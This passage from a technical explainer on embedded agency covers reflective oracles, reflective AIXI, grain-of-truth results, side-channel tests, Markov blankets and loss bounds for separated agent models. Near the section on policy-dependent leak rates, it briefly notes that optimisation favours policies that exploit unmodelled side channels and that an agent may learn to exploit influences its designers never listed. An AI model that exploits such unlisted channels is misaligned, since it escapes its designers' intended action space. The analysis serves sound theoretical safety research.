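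The theorem assumes that the prior contains a grain of truth. Since the other players are Bayesians too, the prior has to cover strategies that depend on priors over strategies. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the optimal strategy for a player whose prior is over that same set.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the best reply under any prior over the set. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed step or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The payoffs can be those of the earlier game between two identical machines: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. If a player is sure that the other will start defecting at step 10, the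 best reply is to start at step 9, which is also a strategy in the set. The player then gets 5 instead of 3 at step 9 and loses nothing later, because cooperation was about to end anyway.

Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, means the set no longer always contains a player's best strategy. A player who suspects the other is playing tit-for-tat may do best to offer cooperation again after a round of mutual defection, and no strategy in the enlarged set does that. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

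Neither very small nor very large sets of strategies help much. A set with one equilibrium strategy per player solves the problem but leaves nothing to learn. The set of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive weight. The computable strategies are countable, but the optimal strategy under a prior over all of them is generally not computable, so it falls outside the set.

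### Why players can't just run each other's programs

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. No cleverer method would let both players predict each other, because if the first were going to choose heads, the second would foresee this and choose tails, and the first would foresee that and choose tails as well.

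Extra computing power of the usual kind doesn't remove the contradiction. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A player with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general can't predict another player that has one.

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise, but it requires an explicit list of the players. Fallenstein and colleagues object that real players are ordinary physical objects, like rocks or clouds. They wanted an agent whose hypotheses are programs for the world, with other agents somewhere inside them.

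### What a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle $O$ takes a query with three parts: a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1. The program may flip coins, and it may consult $O$ itself. The question is whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. If $\lambda(1\mid x)$ and $\lambda(0\mid x)$ are the probabilities of its two possible outputs when it runs with $O$, the oracle has to satisfy

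$$\lambda(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O\text{ answers }1,\qquad \lambda(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O\text{ answers }0.$$

In every other case $O$ may give either answer, or choose between them at random. If $T$ always produces an output, the only such case is when $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$.

If $T$ sometimes runs forever, the oracle's answers are less constrained. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for every $p$ below 0.5 and 0 for every $p$ above 0.7. Leike and colleagues allow any answer in between. A stricter definition requires a single cut-off $q$ from 0.5 to 0.7, with the answer 1 below it and 0 above it. In effect, this divides the missing probability between the two outputs, so that $T$ outputs 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $1-q$. As with normalisation, the agent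 can then no longer represent its own death as missing probability.

Another program can approximate $q$ to any precision by querying $p=1/2$, then $1/4$ or $3/4$, and so on, halving the interval each time. It never has to run $T$, so two programs can predict each other this way without an infinite regress.

### The program that does the opposite

The obvious problem for such an oracle is a version of the liar paradox. Let $T$ be a program that queries the oracle about whether $T$ itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. (A program can refer to its own source code by a standard construction.) If the oracle answers 1 with probability $z$, then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-z$.

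| Probability that the oracle answers 1 | Probability that $T$ outputs 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the middle row is consistent. In every other row, the rules require a definite answer that differs from the oracle's behavior. So every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin flip, and $T$ outputs 0 and 1 equally often. If the query uses 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle likewise answers 1 with probability 0.7, and $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

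A program can't determine for certain that its probability is exactly 1/2, because the search for the cut-off only narrows an interval, and a random answer at the threshold looks the same as a definite one. If a program could determine this and then change its behaviour, the paradox would return.

The table also suggests why reflective oracles exist. If we plot the required answer against $z$, the graph is at 1 for $z$ below 0.5 and at 0 for $z$ above it. A graph that simply jumped from 1 to 0 could miss the diagonal, where the required answer equals the actual one. But the oracle may randomise at the threshold, which fills the jump with a vertical segment that must cross the diagonal. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general result, for all programs and queries at once, with a fixed-point theorem that works on the same principle in infinitely many dimensions.

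Their proof doesn't show how to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues give a procedure that approaches one. At stage $k$, it assigns each of the first $k$ queries in a list a probability of being answered 1, in multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps to check that no answer has broken the rules so far. It then looks for a finer assignment that covers one more query, and if none passes the check, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Each stage has only finitely many assignments to try, so the procedure returns to it only finitely often, and every answer eventually settles. The oracle is therefore *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to it, though nobody can tell when a given answer is close to final.

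A reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. It may give any answer about a program that never stops, so its answers don't show whether a program stops.

### From one query to reflective AIXI

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, needs only one query to choose between them. If $U(0)$ and $U(1)$ are their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

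$$\frac{1+U(1)-U(0)}{2}.$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2 and takes the action the oracle returns. With utilities of 0.7 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 0, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle must answer 1. If the utilities are equal, the oracle may randomise.

In matching pennies, the oracle has to answer randomly. If the first player, who wants to match, chose heads with probability above 0.5, the second would always choose tails, and the first would then always choose tails too, which is a contradiction. The only consistent outcome is that each player's two actions are worth the same and each player chooses heads with probability 0.5. The players' randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Agents that use a reflective oracle in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and each equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it.

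The world program in this construction can contain any number of agents, but the designer also has to supply a second program that gives the outcome of each action the agent might take. This second program is trivial for a world that pays \$20 for action 0 and \$15 for action 1. For a world where the agent is a pattern of cells in an automaton, Fallenstein and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen if a different signal replaced the output of the agent's decision-making component. So the agent's hypotheses can contain the agent, but someone still has to specify where its output occurs and suspend the world's laws there.

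Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute extended the idea from single choices to whole histories and called the result reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to $O$ can generate, with the oracle used to assign any missing probability. Leike and colleagues prove that the weighted mixture of all these environments, with missing probability again assigned by the oracle, is itself in the class. They also prove that for every environment in the class, a program with access to $O$ can carry out an optimal policy, provided it can use the oracle to break ties at random.

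Together these facts solve the grain of truth problem. A program with the oracle can run an agent that is optimal under the mixture, so worlds that contain such agents are among the hypotheses. Unlike AIXI, Reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. Wyeth and Hutter think it is an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness, mainly because a limit-computable oracle gives the agent an algorithm that can be stopped at any time and whose approximations improve the longer it runs.

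### What a grain of truth doesn't guarantee

An agent whose hypotheses include the true world will learn to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may still choose the wrong actions forever. Leike and colleagues show this with two reflective Bayesians who play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins the other, although each could win every round by adapting to its opponent.

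Neither agent adapts, because each has a *dogmatic* prior, which makes it very probable that departing from its routine leads to a hell where it never receives reward again. The agent therefore prefers a certain reward of one third to a near-certainty of none. Its prior includes the true environment, but it never tries the departure that would reveal it.

Thompson sampling avoids the trap. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment over a long stretch, and then draws again. Sometimes it draws an environment in which departing from its routine is worthwhile, so it departs and learns whether that is true. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents in a computable world do this, then for any margin, the probability that a given agent is within that margin of its best response tends to 1. The agents don't need to know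 the game in advance, or even that other agents exist. Their play may remain poor after histories that never occur.

For Bayesians who know the game, the 2016 paper simply cited Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that the 2016 paper didn't state or prove this part quite correctly. They construct a single strategy, computable with the oracle, that gives any series of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other such strategy gives it. A player can use this strategy as a prior over what the others will do. In a computable repeated game, players with this prior come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, as the earlier paper required.

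This is surprising in a game like matching pennies, whose equilibrium is random, because a Bayesian agent never expects to gain by randomising. Economists had published proofs that such learning is impossible under reasonable conditions. One proof, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every random strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy whose actions always have at least some minimum probability under the random one. The oracle's set violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle for the $t$-th program's action and takes the opposite action. Every deterministic program therefore eventually takes an action that has zero probability under that strategy.

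Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave another proof, which adds a small random amount to each payoff. Exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players never randomise, and either player could exploit the other by learning to predict it. But games whose payoffs can change by arbitrary real numbers don't fit into a countable class. The oracle can also produce exact ties, because it determines how the missing probability in the players' beliefs is filled in.

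Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players consult the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and different ones can lead to different equilibria, so sharing an oracle already partly coordinates the players. They speculatively suggest that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture. An agent that uses one oracle to predict itself and its surroundings needs a weaker assumption, since the true environment must be in its hypothesis class but doesn't have to consult the oracle.

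### Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023, originally as a model of how a learner can replace planning with habits. Some reinforcement learning systems search through future moves and then train a network to imitate the results, so that later searches are shorter. Self-AIXI takes this to the extreme by looking only one step ahead and predicting its own behaviour instead of searching further. Wyeth and colleagues think this arguably describes people too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

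Reflective oracles provide the set of policies that the original proof lacked. If Self-AIXI's mixtures of policies and environments both use programs that can query the same oracle, then one such program can carry out Self-AIXI's own policy, so the agent has a grain of truth about itself.

Wyeth proposes a simpler agent, self-reflective AIXI, which also plans one step ahead but has a single distribution over entire histories of actions and percepts. Such a distribution caused problems for joint AIXI because its own actions were too hard for any of its hypotheses to generate. With the oracle, self-reflective AIXI's hypotheses can generate its policy, so the usual learning guarantee applies to the whole history. If its hardware sometimes changes its actions, it can learn that too.

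The two agents seem to hold opposite views of their place in the world. Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as separate things, and self-reflective AIXI assumes no such division. But Wyeth observes that their beliefs differ only by a constant factor. Let $\zeta$ be Self-AIXI's mixture of policies, $\xi$ its mixture of environments, and $M$ the joint distribution, all with the same oracle. Then there are positive constants $c$ and $d$ such that, for every history,

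$$c\prod_{k=1}^{t}\zeta(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\xi(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)\;\le\;M(h_{1:t})\;\le\;d\prod_{k=1}^{t}\zeta(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\xi(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

The left half holds because one can join a program for $\zeta$ and a program for $\xi$ into a single program that alternates between them. That program is one of the hypotheses in $M$, with some fixed weight $c$.

The proof of the right half splits $M$ into two parts. Its predictions of percepts, given the history and the latest action, form an environment that a program with the oracle can generate, so $\xi$ includes it. Its predictions of actions form a policy, which $\zeta$ includes. Multiplying the weights of this environment and policy gives $1/d$. This argument fails without an oracle because a conditional probability from $M$ is a ratio of two numbers, and a program that can only approximate both from below can't in general approximate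 their ratio from below.

Self-AIXI can learn that its actions are evidence about its surroundings, because one of its environments supports the same inferences from actions as the joint distribution. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that its actions are not evidence about its surroundings, because one of its hypotheses treats the agent and environment as independent. Wyeth concludes that the choice between them is little more than an initial bias. If $c$ is $2^{-20}$, the joint distribution's total surprisal over any history is at most 20 bits higher than that of the separated one.

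However, the result applies only to histories that occur. Two distributions can agree closely on these histories and still disagree about what would follow an action the agent never takes.

Wyeth also asks what happens when such an agent reads its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its next action, which resembles the five-and-ten problem. The joint distribution gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so the agent never divides by zero. But nobody has worked out what the agent would expect from actions it considers extremely unlikely.

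### Sink or swim

The swimmer in the earlier example, which Wyeth calls "sink or swim", stays on its island because it doubts that it would swim. With the same values for arriving and drowning, and a probability $p$ of swimming, jumping in is worth

$$10p-100(1-p)=110p-100.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above $10/11$, or about 0.909, so the swimmer's 0.9 is slightly too low. At 0.95, jumping in is worth 4.5. A small difference in self-trust therefore determines whether the agent ever gets the experience that would resolve its uncertainty.

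AIXI can also explore too little if it believes that the environment contains traps. This behavior seems odder here, Wyeth notes, because a designer could prevent it by having the agent plan all its actions in advance. But the agent could then no longer account for the chance that radiation or a faulty circuit might change those actions. Some trade-off between preventing the excessive caution and accounting for such faults seems unavoidable.

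Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust would solve the problem. The theorem assumed that the true environment is deterministic. It stated that for any margin there is a small number $\delta$ such that, if the agent gives a weight of at least $1-\delta$ to the hypothesis that it is in the true environment and will follow its own one-step rule, its policy is within that margin of the best possible. The idea was that an agent that picks the best action now, and correctly expects to do so at every later step, is in effect planning ahead.

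Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The gap is in the first lemma, which replaces the value of each later step with the value of the best action at that step. The replacement is justified only along histories that the agent's own policy can produce, because the agent's estimates may be too low after an action that the policy never takes.

The swimmer shows how this can happen. Suppose it is 99.9% certain that it follows its one-step rule, and that under this rule it stays on the island and never jumps. When it considers what would happen if it jumped, only the remaining 0.1% of its beliefs applies, and these may be hypotheses in which something has gone wrong with it and it drowns. So it stays, which confirms that it follows its rule. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, is in the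 same position. Wyeth thinks a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might repair the theorem.

### Self-predicting agents that meet each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies self-prediction to worlds with several learning agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a policy using past data, which works poorly when the other agents are changing too. Agents in this framework instead predict the future, using hypotheses called *universes*. Each universe describes the agent and its surroundings together, including how all the agents in it learn.

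In such a universe, an agent's beliefs about itself can depend on its beliefs about others. Two agents may be similar because they are copies of one AI model, or because they independently learned the same solution to a task. The framework measures this similarity by how much information their policies share. An agent that notices the similarity can follow evidential decision theory and treat its own choice as evidence about what the other will do.

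In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, suppose an agent expects the other player to make the same choice as itself with probability $s$. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $3s$, and defecting has an expected payoff of $s+5(1-s)=5-4s$. Cooperating is better when $s > 5/7$ (about 0.71), so the players don't have to be identical. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own still defects. Earlier proposals for cooperation between similar agents often let them read each other's source code or gave them a similarity score. Here the agent has to infer the similarity from its joint predictions.

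Agents that reason like this don't necessarily reach a Nash equilibrium, so the paper defines two alternatives. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with that of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the policies are optimal given the agents' actual similarities. Mutual cooperation between identical copies is rational in this sense, although classical game theory rules it out.

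By the convergence theorem, embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come to play approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium. This does not guarantee cooperation. An agent that expects others to defect even if it cooperates has no reason to cooperate, and if it never cooperates, it may never find out that it was wrong.

The first half of the paper assumes a grain of truth, and the second half constructs one using reflective oracles and a Solomonoff prior over universes. It also formalises the earlier point that short programs favour similar agents, by proving that under this prior an agent's policy always shares some information with its environment. The agents therefore start with some expectation that others resemble them. The strength of that expectation depends on the prior, and the case for acting on it depends on accepting evidential reasoning, which a causal decision theorist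 would dispute. The paper offers its agents as a possible gold standard and relates them to current AI agents built on foundation models, which also predict actions and percepts together.

### Unbounded agents in a bounded world

All these agents have unlimited computing power. A limit-computable oracle can be approximated better over time, but there is no bound on how long a useful answer takes. Any agent inside a universe with limited computation is limited too, so Wyeth acknowledges that a theory of unbounded embedded agents risks being a "theory of nothing". One could study ever more powerful agents in ever larger worlds, but the result might depend on how fast the agent's power grows compared with the world's.

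He defends the project by arguing that some problems of embedded agency have little to do with computing limits. An environment can rewrite an agent's code however fast the agent thinks, and copies of an agent raise the same questions at any speed. He no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain how to reason with limited resources, since an agent like AIXI would never have a reason to use a calculator or make notes on paper. Wyeth and Hutter add that it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat opportunities to improve itself, because it has no use for more computing power.

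A full theory of bounded agents would have to identify something like the best program for a given machine. Wyeth points out that even an approximate answer would solve artificial intelligence in practice, so this is a lot to ask of a theory of embeddedness. Yet the theory of reflective oracles still leaves out Emmy, who is smaller than her world. It lets an agent consider worlds that contain its equals, but only worlds whose probabilities the agent can compute to any precision.

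## How accurate the separation is

Whether the separated model is accurate enough for a particular machine depends on how much the machine and its environment affect each other outside the listed percepts and actions, and on how much reward the machine loses as a result.

### A test for side channels

Let $X_t$ be the agent's complete physical state at step $t$, including the action $a_t$ it is sending. Let $Y_t$ be the state of everything else, including the percept $e_t$ at the agent's sensors. If there are no side channels, the rest of the world provides no further information about $X_{t+1}$ once $X_t$ and $e_t$ are known. Likewise, the rest of the agent's state provides no further information about $Y_{t+1}$ once $Y_t$ and $a_t$ are known.

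Information theory has a measure for this. The conditional mutual information $I(B;C\mid D)$ is the average number of bits that $C$ provides about $B$ to someone who already knows $D$. It is zero exactly when $B$ and $C$ are independent given $D$. Without side channels,

$$I(X_{t+1};Y_t\mid X_t,e_t)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y_{t+1};X_t\mid Y_t,a_t)=0.$$

The left-hand quantity measures leaks into the agent, and the right-hand one measures leaks out of it.

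For example, suppose a computer's power line is faulty at half of all steps, at random. The computer crashes with probability 0.1 when the line is faulty and never otherwise, and no percept shows the state of the line. Someone who doesn't know that state gives a crash a probability of 0.05. If $h(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$, then knowing the state of the line reduces the uncertainty by

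$$h(0.05)-\tfrac12h(0.1)\approx0.286-0.235\approx0.05\text{ bits per step.}$$

If the computer could also perceive a warning light that showed the state of the line, the leak would measure zero, but the computer would crash just as often. Passing the test means only that the machine follows some policy, which may not be the one its designers intended. Here, the policy may be "when the warning light is on, crash with probability 0.1".

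Both quantities can also be zero when agent and world are not separate. Suppose a random power surge changes the computer's memory and a lamp in the room during the same step. Neither present state predicts the surge, so both quantities are zero, but the new states of the memory and the lamp are correlated. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, measure this remaining correlation as the information the two next states share once the whole past of both parts is known. They think that a system where it is large is poorly described in terms of perception and action.

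They also prove that when a system is divided into two parts, each part's past has a shortest summary that accounts for its influence on the other part's next state. One summary serves as the percepts and the other as the actions. So a theorist can always make both quantities zero by lengthening the lists of percepts and actions, if necessary until the percept is the entire state of the world. The test is hard to pass only if someone has fixed short lists in advance.

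### Markov blankets

The test resembles the Markov blanket, a concept that has caused much argument in neuroscience and philosophy. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for networks whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. A variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given their values, the variable is independent of everything else in the network.

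The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses blankets in his free energy principle, according to which systems that persist behave as if they were inferring the causes of their sensations. In this theory, the blanket is the boundary of an organism. It consists of sensory states $s$ and active states $a$, and it separates internal states $m$ from external states $y$. Once the system has settled into a steady state, with probabilities $p^*$, the blanket condition is

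$$p^*(y,m\mid s,a)=p^*(y\mid s,a)\,p^*(m\mid s,a).$$

This condition compares the inside and the outside at a single moment, whereas the test above concerns how each changes from one step to the next. Rosas and colleagues point out that the equation stays the same if you swap the inside and the outside, so it can't show which way influence flows. The condition also rules out ordinary memories. If a person remembers where she parked, her internal state carries information about the car, even though her current sensory input and muscle activity may not reflect it. The test for side channels allows such memories because it takes the agent's present state as known.

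In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found two definitions of the blanket in Friston's work. One is the equation above. Under the other, external states can't act directly on internal or active states, and internal states can't act directly on external or sensory states. Biehl and colleagues show with counterexamples that neither definition implies the other.

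Biehl and colleagues also examine an assumption that some later papers add. Together with the restriction on direct influence, it arranges the four groups of states in a chain: external, sensory, active, internal. Sensory states then no longer act directly on internal states, and active states no longer act directly on external ones, so the names "sensory" and "active" may not fit. They conclude that the interpretation in terms of inference doesn't follow from either definition, but they don't reject the general idea. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of the observations are correct but none undermines the principle.

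Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They argue that Friston and others treat Pearl's blanket, which is a property of a model, as a physical boundary without justifying the change. A blanket can be identified only after someone chooses which variables are internal. In a well-known simulation of a primordial soup, for instance, Friston chose the eight most densely coupled particles as the internal ones and counted only electrochemical influences between particles, though the simulation also included Newtonian forces.

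In the knee-jerk reflex, the Markov blanket depends on which state is treated as internal. A doctor's hammer can activate neurons in a patient's spine, and so can a command from the patient's brain, so both are parents of the spinal activity. If the command is the internal state, its blanket includes the hammer. If the spinal activity is the internal state, its blanket includes anyone else who might kick the leg, because the kick and the spinal activity are both parents of the leg's movement. The blanket also depends on the level of detail. A finer model would insert the tendon and the muscle between the hammer and the neurons, and there is always a cause still closer to the neurons.

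Approximate blankets may also be too common to distinguish agents from other things. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) describes work on "soft blankets", which let some influence through, and on an index of how far a system is from having a perfect blanket. In that work, the probability of finding a soft blanket approaches 1 as systems gain more dimensions. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* gives the example of a rock, which has a reasonably clear boundary but can't sensibly be called an agent.

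The forum post *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* presents Sam Eisenstat's objection that a fixed Markov blanket can't follow an agent that moves. In a purely physical model, each variable describes a place at a time, such as what is in the left half of a room at noon. If a robot turns left or right depending on a light, no fixed set of these variables contains the robot and nothing else. A theorist could give the model a variable for the robot, wherever it goes, but would then have to identify the agent before drawing the blanket.

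John Wentworth replied in a comment that a blanket can be any random variable that makes the two sides independent, and doesn't have to be a set of nodes in the network. The temperature of the robot's surface, wherever that surface is, would qualify. The post's author accepted the correction but noted that a blanket this general may lose its connection to cause and effect, and therefore the distinction between inputs and outputs.

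Most of these objections concern the use of blankets to discover agents. They are less of a problem for the side-channel test, which starts with a proposed agent and proposed lists of its percepts and actions, then measures what the lists leave out.

### How much a rare leak can cost

A separated model can be useful even if it isn't exact. The following bound on the loss caused by its inexactness was derived for this text using standard methods.

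Suppose that the model and the physical machine behave identically until a leak occurs. At each step, the chance of a leak is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever has happened so far. The agent acts for $m$ steps, and its total reward lies between 0 and 1. The chance of getting through all $m$ steps without a leak is then at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. A leak can change the total reward by at most 1, so for every policy $\pi$,

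$$\left|V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{model}}\right|\le\delta,\qquad\text{where }\delta=1-(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Now let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that is best in the model, and let $\pi^*$ be the one that is best on the physical machine. The loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ is

$$V^{\pi^*}_{\text{real}}-V^{\hat\pi}_{\text{real}}\;\le\;\left(V^{\pi^*}_{\text{model}}+\delta\right)-\left(V^{\hat\pi}_{\text{model}}-\delta\right)\;\le\;2\delta.$$

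The last step holds because no policy has a higher value in the model than $\hat\pi$. The factor of 2 is needed because the value in the model can be too low for the best policy and too high for $\hat\pi$.

For $m=10{,}000$ steps, the bound gives these figures.

| Chance of a leak per step, $\varepsilon$ | Error in a policy's value, at most | Loss from planning in the model, at most |
|---|---|---|
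| $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.63 | 1.26, so no useful bound |

At $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the bound exceeds 1, which is the most that any policy could lose. The bound is informative only if $m\varepsilon$, roughly the expected number of leaks, is below about 0.69. At one step per second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. In a year, the agent would take about 32 million steps, and $\varepsilon$ would have to be about $3\times10^{-10}$ to keep the loss below 0.02.

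These figures assume that a single leak can ruin everything, but most leaks can't. If each leak changes the expected total reward by at most $c$, the error in a policy's value is at most $cm\varepsilon$. With $c=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the error over 10,000 steps is at most 0.01 and the loss is again at most 0.02, so frequent small leaks may do no more harm than rare catastrophic ones.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects this bound to the test for side channels. Suppose the model already includes a leak's average effect, such as the 5% chance of crashing in the power line example. If the leak carries $I$ bits per step, the chance that it makes the machine depart from the model is on average at most $\sqrt{0.35\,I}$ per step. To guarantee a chance of at most $10^{-6}$ using this inequality, an engineer would have to show that the leak carries less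 than about $3\times10^{-12}$ bits per step, which is probably far too little to measure by watching the machine.

### The leak rate depends on the policy

The bound requires $\varepsilon$ to hold for both $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$. This is stronger than it may seem, because the chance of a leak depends on what the agent does. A robot that wades into a river may have many more leaks than one that stays in a dry room.

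Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible policies, and a leak of any kind destroys it before it receives its reward. For 999 of the policies, the chance of a leak is $10^{-6}$ per step, and each is worth 0.6 in the model. The last policy takes the robot through the river, where the chance is $10^{-3}$ per step. This policy is worth 0.9 in the model, because the river is a short cut and the model contains no leaks.

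An engineer who tests policies at random will measure an average leak rate of about $2\times10^{-6}$. If that rate held for every policy, the loss over 10,000 steps would be at most about 0.04. But the robot chooses the river, where its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 0.00005, so it loses nearly 0.6.

The engineer's estimate fails because optimisation doesn't choose policies at random. The model overrates policies with harmful leaks, so a search for the policy it rates highest is more likely than a random choice to select one. This is how the cleaning robot came to prefer the radioactive room. Leaks can also help an agent. If designers train it by trial and error on the real machine, it may learn to exploit an influence they never listed as an action.

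If leaks can only reduce reward, the model never underestimates a policy's reward, so the loss is at most $\delta$ instead of $2\delta$, and only the leak rate of the chosen policy matters. The engineer could therefore let the robot plan first and then measure leaks under the policy it selects. If the rate is too high, the engineer can exclude that policy and repeat the process.

The test for side channels has the same limitation, because mutual information depends on how often each situation occurs. If an agent has never been near water, measurements of its past behaviour may show no leak, even if water would badly damage it.

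### The boundary as a summary

Under Wentworth's broader definition of a blanket, the boundary between agent and environment can be an abstraction. Close up, a calculator and the desk it lies on are just atoms pushing on one another. From across the room, the number on its display is almost the only thing about the calculator that makes a difference, because noise in the air and light in between wipes out finer details, such as the voltage of a single transistor.

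On this view, an agent's actions summarize whatever about the agent still affects distant things, and its observations summarize whatever about distant things still affects the agent. The separated model is accurate to the extent that these summaries account for the influence between the agent and distant things. Programmers call an abstraction "leaky" when details it should hide affect the result, and a side channel is a leak of this kind.

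A simple calculation shows how noise hides details. Suppose a bit has to pass through 20 links, each of which flips it with probability 0.1. The bit that arrives is the original one with probability

$$\tfrac12\left(1+0.8^{20}\right)\approx0.506,$$

so it provides only about 0.0001 bits of information. But if the machine sends a million copies and each meets its own independent noise, a majority vote among the copies that arrive will almost certainly recover the original. A digit on a display involves an enormous number of atoms, so it survives the journey.

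The same arithmetic shows why noise alone can't close a side channel. If a transistor holds the same bit for a million steps, an observer who takes one noisy reading at each step can recover that bit too. Whether a detail counts as lost depends on the observer's instruments and patience. "Distant" therefore has to mean more than far away in space, since an antenna in the next building may pick up more from a circuit than a person sitting beside it.

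On this view, an observation is a fact about distant things, and noise can distort it on the way to the agent, so the agent can be uncertain about its own observations. In the usual model, a percept is the data that reaches the agent, so the agent knows it exactly. The eye, the photoreceptors and the optic nerve all carry much the same information about distant things, so a theorist can place the agent's input boundary at any of them and get nearly the same summary.

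### The energy cost of observation

Noise and shielding can make side channels very weak, but a physical agent can't observe anything without exchanging energy with its surroundings. Fields (2014), in *Building the Observer into the System*, traces this argument to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Acquiring and recording one bit takes at least

$$kT\ln2$$

of energy, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At body temperature (310 kelvin), this comes to about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. Fields says that this tiny value justified the ideal in classical physics of a detached observer who has no effect on what is observed. Since the value isn't zero, he calls the detached observer "a mere approximation", one that may sometimes or even always fail.

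An agent that recorded a billion bits per second at this minimum cost would use only about $3\times10^{-12}$ watts. Real computers use far more, but their heat seldom affects their reward, except in games like Heating Up that are designed so that it does. Fields's argument therefore shows that the separation is never exact, but not that the error is large. The size of the error depends on whether the energy used affects anything that influences the reward.

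Fields also argues that an agent can't establish from its own observations that it has no side channels. He relies on Edward Moore's 1956 theorem that no finite series of observations can determine everything a black box will do. A black box is a system that an observer knows only through its inputs and outputs, so it might contain a timer that changes its behaviour after a very large number of steps. Fields concludes that an engineer can't prove that a black box on her workbench is independent of her heartbeat or the phases of the Moon.

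Any estimate of the leak rate $\varepsilon$ therefore always rests partly on assumption. If the rate is constant and leaks at different steps are independent, three million steps without a leak give 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-6}$. In a world with one of Moore's timers, the rate isn't constant, and the agent may have no way to tell.

### Moving the boundary

As with Cartesian frames, a theorist can divide the same world into agent and environment in many ways. The effect of this choice on leaks is easier to follow if each step of the loop consists of four maps, with names adapted from a military model of decision-making.

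| Map | What its result should depend on | Example of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Observe: produces the next percept | The world and the action | The agent's processor heats its camera and blurs the picture |
| Orient: updates the agent's internal state | The percept and the internal state | A power cut erases part of the agent's memory |
| Decide: chooses the next action | The internal state | Electrical interference changes a command |
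| Execute: changes the world | The world and the action | Somebody reads the agent's memory and acts on what it contains |

Leaks in "observe" and "execute" let the agent's hidden state affect the world, and leaks in "orient" and "decide" let the world's hidden state affect the agent. A predictor that scans an agent's program and fills a box based on what it finds depends on a leak in "execute".

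Suppose an engineer moves the boundary outward to include the camera in the agent. The percept is now the light that reaches the lens. Heat passing from the processor to the camera stays inside the agent, so it is no longer a leak. But rain that gets into the camera now affects the agent's own parts without arriving as a percept. Before the move, the rain only changed the pictures the camera sent, which could be described as part of an ordinary environment. Extending the boundary around the whole world would remove every leak, but it would also leave no environment.

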